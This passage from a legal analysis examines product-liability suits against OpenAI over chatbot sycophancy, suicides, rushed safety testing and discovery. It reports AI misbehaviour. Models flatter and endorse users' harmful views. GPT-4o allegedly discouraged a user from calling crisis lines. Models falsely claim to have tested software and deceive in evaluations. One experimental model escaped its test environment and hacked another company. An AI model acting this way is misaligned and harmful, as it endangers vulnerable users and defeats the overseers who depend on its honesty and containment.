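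### Where scholars and legislators place AI errors

Recent scholarship leans towards design and warning claims, but not unanimously. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026), which examines fabricated material in lawyers' court filings, argues that fabrication is a foreseeable engineering risk if it is a calculable consequence of a model's architecture and input. The same reasoning applies at least partly to crisis conversations. Nobody can predict which user will get a harmful reply, but a developer can estimate how often such replies occur and try to reduce the number.

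AI systems are so opaque that many tort scholars doubt plaintiffs can prove a defect at all. According to an abstract on LexBlog of another Geistfeld paper, under mainstream tort theory commercial distributors of AI would then have to pay for the harm without such proof. Geistfeld thinks the theory is biased towards this result. Abraham and Sharkey's reply to the opacity objection, that a court can judge behaviour without explaining it, also applies here.

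A design defect claim fits most of the current suits best. The chance of a harmful reply comes from the model, which all users share, and developers can measure and change that chance. But design claims also require the most evidence, and families will usually need the developer's own test data to compare the model with a safer version.

Legislators have drafted bills that classify defects differently. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, provides for claims over defective design, inadequate warnings and broken express warranties. Its synopsis does not mention manufacturing defects. The federal AI LEAD Act has a similar category, but replaces "manufacturing" with "development or process used to produce", as Leake Andersson points out. That phrase might cover training, in which case a fault shared by every copy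 of a model could fall into a category meant for individual defective units. The bill would also let plaintiffs challenge a "manifestly unreasonable" design without proposing an alternative, but it does not define that term.

European courts can avoid much of this sorting because the EU's new Product Liability Directive does not require claimants to choose between design, manufacturing and warning defects. The directive also covers psychological harm, which American product law does not always do. In December 2025 a federal court in New York dismissed addiction claims against the gambling company DraftKings because the state's product liability law requires a physical injury, as Arnold & Porter notes. A New York user who developed delusions but suffered no physical injury might therefore lose a product claim whichever defect they alleged.

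## What knowing about sycophancy obliges a developer to do

Negligence and warning claims both depend on what the developer knew or should have known. In spring 2025, OpenAI disclosed part of what it knew about sycophancy in two published accounts of how it had released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users too much. Plaintiffs now quote the first account in their complaints.

### How training on approval produces sycophancy

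Developers turn a language model into an assistant partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of reply that people rate highly. The training scores often come from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which of two replies a person would prefer.

*Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) recounts a 2023 study in which Sharma and colleagues found that five leading AI assistants were consistently sycophantic. The study also found that people's recorded preferences tended to favour replies that matched a user's views over accurate ones.

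*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how training can turn raters' slight preference for agreement into a strong habit in the assistant. The reward model learns to score agreement higher, and training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an assistant agrees with a user's mistaken belief half the time, and raters choose the agreeing reply over the correcting one 55% of the time. A standard reward model would score the agreeing reply higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Training multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(0.2/β), where β controls how strongly training keeps the assistant close to its starting point. If β is 0.1, the odds rise from even to about 7.4 to 1, so the assistant agrees about 88% of the time.

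Real training combines many signals, so no developer could calculate the result as exactly as in this example. But the example shows why a developer can expect sycophancy without wanting it. The same paper derives a correction that stays as close as possible to the usual training result while preventing sycophancy from rising above its pre-RLHF level. A plaintiff could cite this correction as a safer design, but a mathematical result does not show that the method would work well in ChatGPT, and the paper appeared too late to apply to the deaths in the current suits.

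### Sycophancy's measured effects on users

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026) provides some of the best evidence on how sycophancy affects users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues first tested 11 models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

One set of prompts consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers picked posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. Another set contained 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed 47%.

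A defence expert would probably attack the 47% figure because it excludes replies that took no clear side. The typical model took a side on only about 1,400 of the 6,560 statements, so it endorsed roughly a tenth of all 6,560.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict where most people would blame them, and read either a sycophantic reply or one that disagreed with them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. The sycophantic chat made people about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts, at up to 62% and 28%.

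The experiments are good evidence that flattery caused these changes, because the researchers randomly assigned participants to the two kinds of reply. However, they measured opinions and intentions after a brief exchange, not depression, delusions or self-harm, so they do not settle whether months of such conversations can cause a suicide.

Participants also trusted the sycophantic replies more and were more inclined to use the model again, so a developer that relies on customer approval may reward the behaviour that misleads people. A warm, humanlike tone made no significant difference to participants' judgements. This is a problem for plaintiffs because Judge Conway counted human mannerisms as design in *Garcia*, but these experiments suggest that the harm comes from what the model tells people, which is harder to separate from content.

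### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. It combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company had also seen ChatGPT's memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

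Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests, asked experts to try the model and gave it to a small group of users. The automated results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the update. Some of the experts felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and had not told the experts to look for it, so it had to weigh their unease against encouraging numbers. It decided to release the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

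The company had safety tests that could stop a release, but they mostly concerned malicious users. It also checked how the model answered questions about suicide and health. A model could pass those checks and still, over several weeks, agree with a despairing user that nothing will improve.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributed the problem to an excessive focus on short-term feedback and described the model's replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous". About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

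In a fuller account on 2 May, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch even when user ratings looked good, and explain known limitations when it announced updates.

The earlier version of GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for several more months. OpenAI withdrew it in August 2025 but brought it back for paying subscribers after they complained, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, except in some business and education customers' custom chatbots, which kept it until 3 April (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). Other companies could still use it through the API. OpenAI (2026) attributed the retirement to improvements in newer models and to low use, with only 0.1% of users still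 choosing GPT-4o each day. It mentioned neither sycophancy nor the lawsuits, so plaintiffs will struggle to present the retirement as an admission.

### What OpenAI knew before each death

Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, his parents quote the "overly supportive" sentence as an admission about GPT-4o in general, but OpenAI wrote it about a version that Adam never used. They may get more help from OpenAI's May account, in which the company wrote that it had discussed the risks of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" and already had research under way on emotional reliance. OpenAI gave no dates, so the Raines would need discovery to show that those discussions began before Adam's death.

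The timing is better for Kristie Carrier, who sued OpenAI in San Francisco in June 2026 (*Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation*). Her daughter Alice, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, died by suicide on 2 July 2025, two months after OpenAI's second account. Carrier alleges that when Alice objected to calling a crisis line, GPT-4o stopped suggesting it and began criticising crisis lines itself. If the chat log confirms this, it would be a clear example of sycophancy in a dangerous situation.

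Carrier also blames the April update for making GPT-4o more sycophantic. Her first example is a reply from 21 April, three days before OpenAI began releasing the update. That date undermines her claim about the update but may strengthen her wider case, because it suggests that the version OpenAI went back to was sycophantic too.

### From foreseeable harm to a duty to act

A developer's knowledge of sycophancy matters first to whether the harm was foreseeable. A company must take reasonable care against the kinds of harm it could reasonably expect, even if it could not predict the details. The Raines allege that OpenAI could foresee that vulnerable users "would develop psychological dependencies" on GPT-4o and turn to it in a crisis. In the Florida State University case, OpenAI's defence is that it could not have known the shooter's plans. That defence is less useful against a user's family,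 because the family does not have to show that OpenAI could identify the particular user in advance.

OpenAI has a better answer for the period around GPT-4o's release. In its May 2025 account, it wrote that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it "didn't see as much even a year ago". The Raines reply by citing OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's remark that teenagers use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach". OpenAI would find it hard to deny that it could foresee the danger in Alice Carrier's case, because it had already written that sycophancy could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. That June, the *New York Times* also reported that chatbot conversations had sent some users "spiraling", in an article that prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy.

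Carrier cites a California statute that prevents a company from defending itself by arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. This limits a developer's ability to object that nobody programmed the model to flatter people. The statute still lets developers present evidence about foreseeability, so OpenAI can argue that it did not expect the behaviour.

Once a harm is foreseeable, a careful company has to look for it. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case under Texas law, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and required them to test their products. By that standard, a frontier developer should have known about the 2023 research on sycophancy even if none of its staff had read it. OpenAI could still argue that in early 2025 developers had no settled way to test for sycophancy before release.

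That argument became much weaker after OpenAI published its two accounts, both for OpenAI and for Google and Anthropic, which could read them too. Cheng and colleagues later tested models from all three companies, so a developer that released a model in late 2026 without checking for sycophancy would have trouble explaining why. Checking user ratings would not be enough, because OpenAI's experience showed that people may like a sycophantic model.

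### Warning users and correcting the model

Knowing about a danger can also oblige a developer to warn people about it. The Raines argue that a reasonable company would have told users, families and regulators that ChatGPT's protections weaken in long conversations.

OpenAI's posts in April and May 2025 would make a poor public warning, although OpenAI might cite them as one. Most users do not read a company's blog, and anyone who read these posts would also have learned that OpenAI had withdrawn the sycophantic version. They could reasonably have concluded that the danger was over.

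Even a prominent warning might do little. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from an AI system and others that it came from a person, and flattery influenced both groups about equally. They did not test a warning about flattery itself, which might work better.

Correcting the model would protect users who ignore warnings. American law limits when manufacturers must repair products they have already sold. Under the Restatement (Third), a seller is generally liable for failing to recall a product only if the government ordered the recall, or if the seller started one voluntarily and carried it out carelessly. California goes further. In *Hernandez v. Badger Construction Equipment* (1994), an appeals court accepted that a crane maker could be negligent for failing to run an adequate campaign to refit its old cranes.

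The usual reason for caution is cost, since a manufacturer may have to find thousands of owners and persuade them to bring the product in. But OpenAI replaced GPT-4o for everyone in about a day. The quick rollback is good evidence that the company took care once it noticed the problem, but it also shows that OpenAI could have acted earlier at little cost. The dispute in *Carrier* will probably be about whether restoring the previous version was enough, or whether OpenAI should also have fixed the sycophancy that remained.

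European law is firmer on this point. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably did not exist at release. The new Product Liability Directive removes that defence if the defect comes from a lack of safety updates the manufacturer could have supplied.

### Punitive damages

Knowledge can also increase the damages a developer pays. California allows punitive damages, which punish the defendant instead of compensating the victim, if the plaintiff proves malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. Malice includes conscious disregard for other people's safety, which requires proof that the defendant knew its conduct would probably be dangerous and deliberately failed to prevent the harm. If the defendant is a corporation, an officer, director or senior manager generally must have had that knowledge or approved the conduct.

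In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a fire in a Ford Pinto. Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and its managers went ahead with production although they knew of inexpensive ways to make the tank safer.

Nothing OpenAI has published about the April update is as damaging. A tester's feeling that a model is slightly off is much weaker evidence of danger than a ruptured fuel tank, and the quick rollback suggests that OpenAI did not simply disregard the risk. Both complaints nevertheless allege conscious disregard. After describing GPT-4o's flattery, *Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation* alleges that "OpenAI knew exactly what it was doing," but the evidence it then cites is OpenAI's April post, which describes a mistake. Carrier would have a stronger argument if discovery showed that between May and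 July 2025 senior staff learned the restored version was still endangering distressed users and chose not to change it.

### System cards as notice and as warnings

Frontier developers also publish system cards, which describe how they tested a model and what faults they found. These can include deception, false claims to have finished a task and, more recently, sycophancy. If plaintiffs can use OpenAI's posts to show what it knew, they could use a developer's system cards in the same way.

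The argument for treating an entry in the card as notice is that the developer wrote and dated the card and released the model anyway, so it cannot later claim ignorance. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it had used its tests for deception and invented facts more to track progress than to block releases. A plaintiff injured by a deceptive reply could quote that as evidence that the company measured a fault without acting on it.

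The Raines already rely on a system card, but OpenAI published it about four months after Adam died. They allege that GPT-4o scored 100% on a self-harm measure in single-message tests, but 73.5% in the longer conversations OpenAI used to evaluate GPT-5. Those scores may show what OpenAI could have discovered earlier, but not what it knew in April 2025.

Developers can reply that an entry in a card often reveals little about who might get hurt. A test may use an artificial situation designed to provoke deception, and the result may not predict how the model treats a student or a patient. How much an entry reveals also depends on how specific it is, as three invented examples show.

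| Invented entry | What it shows the developer knew | How useful it is as a warning |
|---|---|---|
| The model sometimes agrees with false statements. | The behaviour exists. | Not very, because it mentions no injury. |
| In long conversations, the model endorses delusional beliefs more often. | The behaviour is worse in a situation that could be dangerous. | Somewhat, for a reader who understands the risk. |
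| Some users with psychosis became more ill after long conversations with the model. | The model may injure a recognisable group of people. | Very, if those users or their families see it. |

The first entry would rarely be enough to prove negligence. The second is the difficult case, because the developer does not yet know of any injury but has good reason to look for one. With the third, a developer that did nothing would be in serious legal trouble, and a jury might consider punitive damages.

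Besides sycophancy, a developer might report that its model sometimes claims to have tested software when it has not. These false claims usually result in wasted time or a broken program. Tort law generally does not compensate customers for purely financial losses when a product fails to work, so they would have to rely on the contract. But if the developer knew that hospitals used the model to check software for drug doses, the same report would be notice of a physical danger.

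The entry might also protect the developer if the person relying on the model was an expert. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), the California Supreme Court rejected a warning claim by an air-conditioning technician because people with that training should already have known about the hazard. A developer could similarly argue that a hospital's software engineers should know what a system card contains. The argument would fail against Adam Raine's parents, who had no reason to read a technical document about the chatbot their son used for homework. A warning has to reach the people at risk, or someone who can protect them, in words they are likely to understand.

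Many entries will therefore be too general to prove that the developer knew of a particular danger, and too obscure to warn the public about it. But even a general entry should oblige the developer to find out whether the behaviour is hurting anyone, for example by studying complaints and comparing how distressed users fare with different versions of the model. Not having investigated is a poor defence in a negligence case, because a company can be liable for a danger it should have known about. It may be a better defence against punitive damages, which require actual knowledge, unless the plaintiff can show that the company deliberately avoided finding out.

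By May 2025, OpenAI's knowledge of sycophancy was close to the second entry in the table. That October it published an estimate of how many users showed signs of suicidal planning, but the estimate does not show whether ChatGPT had made any of them worse. If OpenAI had no better evidence by the time Alice Carrier died, a jury may have to decide whether it should have looked for it.

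## Safety tests and release schedules as evidence

The Raines also argue that OpenAI gave itself too little time to look for dangers before it released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. That allegation could support their negligence claims and their request for punitive damages. For now it rests mostly on press reports, and they will need OpenAI's internal records to prove it.

### The May 2024 release of GPT-4o

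In their *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines allege that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, but that Altman moved the launch up after learning that Google would unveil a new Gemini model on 14 May. They say that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

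The one-week figure comes from a July 2024 Washington Post article. Employees told the newspaper that OpenAI had hurried the tests, and one complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A member of the preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, conceded that the timing had been "squeezed" but said that a week had been enough to complete the tests. The Raines quote the concession but omit the statement that a week was enough.

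Named former employees said less about GPT-4o than the Raines suggest. Jan Leike, who co-led a team on long-term safety, wrote after resigning that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", but he was criticizing the company's priorities in general. William Saunders described rushed safety work, but he had left OpenAI in February 2024, three months before GPT-4o launched. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, resigned the day after the launch, and the Raines blame the launch for his resignation too. He had voted to remove Altman six months earlier, so he may have had other reasons for leaving.

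An OpenAI spokesperson told the Post that the company had not cut corners, although the launch had been stressful for staff. In the system card it published that August, OpenAI wrote that more than 100 outside testers had worked with versions of the model from early March to late June. Both accounts can be true, because OpenAI may have spent months on outside red teaming and only a week on its final tests for catastrophic risks. By those dates, some red teaming continued for weeks after the model's public release.

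No court appears to have decided whether OpenAI hurried the tests. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) repeated the allegation in June 2026 but adds little independent support. Several of its sentences match the Raines' complaint almost word for word, and its footnotes cite press articles from 2024.

### Carelessness, defect and conscious disregard

Evidence of a hurried schedule is most useful in a negligence case, where jurors consider whether a careful developer would have tested more before release. Planning documents could show which tests OpenAI had scheduled, which it dropped and why.

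A company's own safety rules can also be used against it. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), the California Supreme Court held that jurors in a suit over a fatal crash with a police car should have seen the police department's driving rules. Such rules are evidence of what reasonable care requires, although they do not set the legal standard. The Raines cite OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks, and say it required third-party audits for high-risk systems. OpenAI rated GPT-4o as medium risk, so it can reply that this requirement never applied.

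A short schedule does not prove that the model was defective, or that more testing would have saved anyone. In *Valentine v. Baxter Healthcare* (1999), a breast implant case, a California appeals court rejected a separate claim for failure to run long-term tests, because nobody knew what those tests would have shown. The Raines therefore have to show what a longer evaluation would have found. That will be difficult if OpenAI rushed only the catastrophic-risk tests, which in 2024 covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and a model's ability to act autonomously. Spending more time on those tests might not have shown how GPT-4o responds to a suicidal teenager.

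The release schedule hardly matters under strict liability, because the family does not have to prove carelessness. Test results and earlier versions of the product matter more, because they can show how dangerous the design was and whether a safer one was feasible. The Raines rely on OpenAI's 2022 guidelines, which required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. OpenAI replaced them with the first Model Spec on 8 May 2024, five days before the launch. Under the new rules, ChatGPT was to offer crisis resources but "should not change or quit the conversation".

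The Raines interpret OpenAI's 2022 guidelines as a ban on any discussion of suicide. Such a ban would be good evidence of a feasible alternative, because OpenAI would already have used it for almost two years. But their interpretation goes further than the words they quote, which define self-harm content as content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. Discovery could show how the older models actually behaved.

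The allegation that Altman overruled his staff matters most for punitive damages, because the award depends on what senior management knew or approved. But the Raines would have to find out what the staff told him. A request for two more weeks would show only that he was in a hurry, but a warning that the model had given suicide instructions to testers posing as teenagers would be evidence that he knew of a probable danger.

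A company's failure to run safety tests can support punitive damages if it already had warning signs. In *West v. Johnson & Johnson* (1985), a California appeals court upheld an award against a tampon maker that had tested its product inadequately and received complaints of infections. OpenAI had a much milder warning sign. Its system card for GPT-4o reports that some users in early testing spoke to the model as if they had formed a bond with it. OpenAI considered these cases benign but wrote that it needed to study the effects over longer periods. It published the card in August 2024, a month before Adam Raine began using ChatGPT regularly.

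### Faults that tests of single replies can miss

A developer can also run the wrong tests even when it takes plenty of time. The Raines allege that OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o almost entirely with single prompts, where a tester asked one harmful question and recorded the answer. The model got a perfect score on self-harm this way, but its score fell to 73.5% in OpenAI's later test of longer conversations.

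A model can get a perfect score on single-prompt tests and still give harmful replies to a heavy user. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests, the tester can be 95% confident only that its true failure rate is below about 0.3%, because a model with that failure rate would pass all 1,000 about one time in 20. At that rate, someone who sent 377 messages flagged for self-harm, as Adam reportedly did, could expect about one harmful reply.

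This calculation assumes that the failure rate stays constant, but it may rise as a conversation gets longer. A model bases each reply on the earlier messages in the conversation and anything stored in its memory. After weeks of talk about hopelessness, those messages may include hundreds of the model's own sympathetic replies. A test that begins with an empty conversation doesn't reproduce these conditions. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that parts of a model's safety training "may degrade" in long exchanges, so ChatGPT might suggest a suicide hotline at first but break its rules many messages later.

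OpenAI wrote that it had learned this "over time" but gave no dates. If its staff knew before the launch, the Raines would have a better case for punitive damages. If they found out between the launch and Adam's death, the dispute would be about whether OpenAI should have warned users or corrected the model.

Some faults do not show up in any single reply. Most evaluators would probably pass a reply in which a chatbot tells a lonely teenager that it is always there to listen. But if the chatbot says this every night while he stops confiding in his family, an evaluator would need the whole chat history to notice the problem.

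Developers can test long conversations without waiting weeks, for example by using a second model to simulate a distressed user for hundreds of turns. A one-week schedule therefore did not rule out such tests, and three more months of testing single prompts would not have been a substitute for them. The Raines' criticism of OpenAI's test design is stronger than their criticism of how long the company spent testing.

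The 73.5% score also helps them with the problem in *Valentine*, because it gives some idea of what a better test would have found. The comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI made the newer test harder as well as longer. OpenAI could also argue that simulated users behave differently from real ones.

### How plaintiffs obtain testing records

In discovery, plaintiffs can ask for test results, launch approvals, staff objections and successive versions of the behaviour rules, and they can question employees under oath. They also need the version of the model that the user talked to. OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times, so to rerun Adam's conversations accurately, an expert would need the parameters, system prompt and safety filters that ChatGPT was using at the time. A judge can penalise a company that destroys such evidence when it expects a lawsuit.

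Newspaper quotations from anonymous employees are hearsay, so the families will generally have to find those employees and get their testimony. Internal messages can also raise hearsay problems. Federal courts usually let a plaintiff use an employee's statements about their own work against the employer, while California state courts generally require that the employee had authority to speak for the company. A tester's email could therefore be easier to use in *Lyons*, which is in federal court, than in *Raine*. Even in state court, a plaintiff could use the email to show that managers had received a warning, though not necessarily that the warning was correct.

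OpenAI may object that its testing methods are trade secrets. Judges often respond with a protective order, which lets the other side's lawyers and experts see the material but restricts how they use and share it. But in *Bridgestone/Firestone v. Superior Court* (1992), a case about a tyre failure, a California appeals court refused to make the manufacturer reveal its rubber formulas because the plaintiffs had not shown that they needed them to prove their case. OpenAI could use that decision to resist handing over GPT-4o's parameters. Test results would be harder to withhold because they bear directly on whether the model was safe.

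Lawyer-client privilege protects requests for legal advice and the advice itself, but not the underlying facts. OpenAI could withhold an email asking its lawyers about the risks of a launch, but it could not make a test result secret by sending the lawyers a copy. Companies sometimes claim privilege over documents it doesn't cover. In the federal social media litigation, a judge ordered Meta to re-review its privilege claims on 300 documents after the plaintiffs' lawyers complained of a "culture of privilege abuse". According to Law360's *Meta Celebrates 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*, their evidence included Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", the abbreviation lawyers use to mark withheld documents.

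A company that defends a decision by citing its lawyers' advice may have to disclose that advice. Florida's complaint, relying on a New Yorker article, alleges that in 2023, before GPT-4o, Altman cited legal advice when he told OpenAI's president that a new model did not need a safety review. When asked about this, the general counsel allegedly replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression".

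In the coordinated ChatGPT cases, a single team of lawyers can now pursue these records for all the families. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August Judge Schulman appointed four co-lead lawyers, a liaison lawyer and a six-member steering committee. Another plaintiff, the woman who accused her ex-boyfriend of using ChatGPT to harass her, requested expedited discovery to get evidence sooner in Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026).

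Copyright suits suggest how judges treat AI companies' internal records. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) describes a dispute in which the plaintiffs wanted all of a dataset that OpenAI used to train GPT-4, and OpenAI offered only documents of at least 20,000 words. In another case, a judge ordered OpenAI to give newspapers 20 million anonymised user logs. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025), OpenAI had not explained how users' privacy was at risk when a protective order was already in place. That reasoning would also weaken a general claim that testing records are too sensitive to share.

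Plaintiffs can keep some of their own tests private. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), authors prompted ChatGPT to summarise their books, and OpenAI asked for all their prompts and results, including those that did not support their claims. The court protected them as work product, material that lawyers prepare for litigation, according to Akin Gump's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* (2026). OpenAI might get the same protection for tests that its lawyers commissioned after a family sued. It would struggle to protect routine pre-release tests, because those are part of its ordinary business.

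Even records under a protective order can become public if someone files them in court. The judge who ordered the release of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats rejected OpenAI's claim that they were confidential and had most of the redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). Plaintiffs can then reuse what other lawsuits have made public. The Raines cite a hearing transcript from the copyright litigation that describes how OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse requests, and Florida quotes a former board member's court testimony about a "toxic culture of lying" under Altman.

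### The states' claims about hurried releases

Attorneys general can demand records before they sue. In June 2026, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI for information that included its internal policies on safety testing before releases, according to The Next Web (2026). The subpoena was part of an investigation by several states, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI promised to respond "constructively".

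Florida had sued on 1 June. Its complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's parental-control page, as the University of Auckland's *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?* (2026) points out, and then contrasts the company's assurances with its alleged conduct. Under its law on unfair and deceptive trade practices, Florida claims that OpenAI acted unfairly by offering a dangerous product without adequate safety testing, and that it deceived consumers by claiming that the testing was adequate.

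For the deception claim, Florida has to prove that a statement or omission was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to that person's detriment. It does not have to prove that hurried tests caused a particular death, so it avoids the causation problem the Raines face under *Valentine*. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, meaning one where the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. This standard is much lower than California's test for punitive damages. Florida also wants to hold Altman personally liable.

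The weak point is the word "adequate", which OpenAI can argue is a matter of opinion. It can also argue that a general statement, such as safety being "core to our mission", is too vague to mislead anyone. Precise claims would be easier to disprove. For example, OpenAI announced when it launched GPT-4o that more than 70 outside experts had tested the model, and its records should show who they were and what they examined.

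The eight states that sued in October make almost the same accusation. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of misleading people about how adequately ChatGPT was tested while undermining safety for profit. They also allege that OpenAI created rogue models that hacked into other companies and lied to users. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the states want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless the models can be shown to be aligned with human values.

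At the announcement, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused the company of treating children as "lab rats" in "a race to be the first". She quoted Altman's recent remark that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). A jury might take the remark as indifference to harm, but it is poor evidence of what Altman knew when GPT-4o launched in May 2024, because he made it more than two years later.

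The age of the evidence also affects what the states can win. OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, and Fortune notes that all the allegations may predate that version. Old test records can still support penalties for past conduct, but a judge deciding whether to order changes will be more interested in tests of the current product. The watchdog Common Sense Media said in October that some of the new teen protections did not work as intended.

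### Published frameworks, outside reviews and incidents

Plaintiffs suing over newer models will have more public documents to compare with a developer's conduct. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish safety plans and, when they release a new frontier model, to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. A plaintiff could check what a developer promised in its plan against what it reported at launch. The law also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Developers' reports to the state about critical incidents are exempt from public records requests, so plaintiffs would probably have to seek them in discovery.

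Like the safety plans, outside reviews may be of little use in a suicide case. METR and Apollo Research, two groups that evaluate AI models, assessed GPT-4o's ability to act autonomously and to scheme, not how it treated distressed users. OpenAI made a more relevant commitment in October 2025, when it wrote that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. If it later released a model without those tests, a plaintiff could cite the commitment in the same way as the police rules in *Dillenbeck*.

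A safety framework may also let a developer respond to competitors' releases. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI were later sued over a rushed launch, it could argue that it had followed its published policy. Jurors could reject that argument, because a company cannot set its own standard of care.

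Incident records can show that the testing itself was careless. In July 2026 an experimental OpenAI model escaped its test environment through a software vulnerability, reached the internet and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. The following month, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and other attorneys general wrote in a letter to OpenAI that the company had run the test without its usual safeguards against high-risk cyber activity and had failed to confirm that the test environment was isolated.

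Fifteen states joined that effort and asked OpenAI to preserve its documents and protect whistleblowers, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Those documents could show whether anyone had checked the test's isolation or objected to running it. Other developers can learn from the incident, so one that ran a similar test without checking its isolation would find it hard to argue that an escape was unforeseeable.

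## Whether liability discourages safety research and repairs

If plaintiffs can use a developer's test results against it, the developer has a reason to run fewer tests. If an OpenAI study found that long conversations make depressed users worse, for example, plaintiffs could use it to prove that the company knew of the danger. If OpenAI then fixed the model, jurors might take the fix as an admission that the old version was unsafe. After juries ruled against Meta in March 2026, *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* (Vanian, 2026) said that AI companies must ask whether to keep funding research on their users or suppress it.

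American law protects repairs much better than it protects research, so the worry about research is the more serious one.

### Repairs made after an injury

Lawyers call a repair or safety change made after an injury a "subsequent remedial measure". In federal court, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars plaintiffs from using one to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. The drafters' notes to *Rule 407* (2010) give two reasons. A repair is weak evidence of fault, because people also make repairs after pure accidents. More importantly, the law should not discourage people from making things safer.

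Plaintiffs can still use a repair to show that a safer design was feasible, if the defendant disputes that. OpenAI's October 2025 update improved ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations, by the company's own estimates. If OpenAI argues in *Lyons*, the federal case, that it could not have built such safeguards earlier, Soelberg's estate can cite the update in response. OpenAI could avoid this by conceding that the safeguards were feasible, but it would lose a useful defence.

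Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code excludes evidence of later repairs only when it is offered to prove "negligence or culpable conduct". In *Ault v. International Harvester Co*, a passenger was seriously injured when an off-road vehicle plunged into a canyon, and the manufacturer later switched from aluminium to iron for the gear box. Justice Mosk (1974) held that section 1151 does not apply to strict liability, because strict liability does not depend on culpable conduct. He also thought it "manifestly unrealistic" that a mass producer would leave a product unimproved, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep one improvement out of evidence.

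Justice Clark dissented, writing that carmakers make hundreds of changes to each new model and that jurors who hear about only one may treat it as an admission of fault. His objection applies well to chatbots, because developers often update models to make them cheaper or more capable as well as safer.

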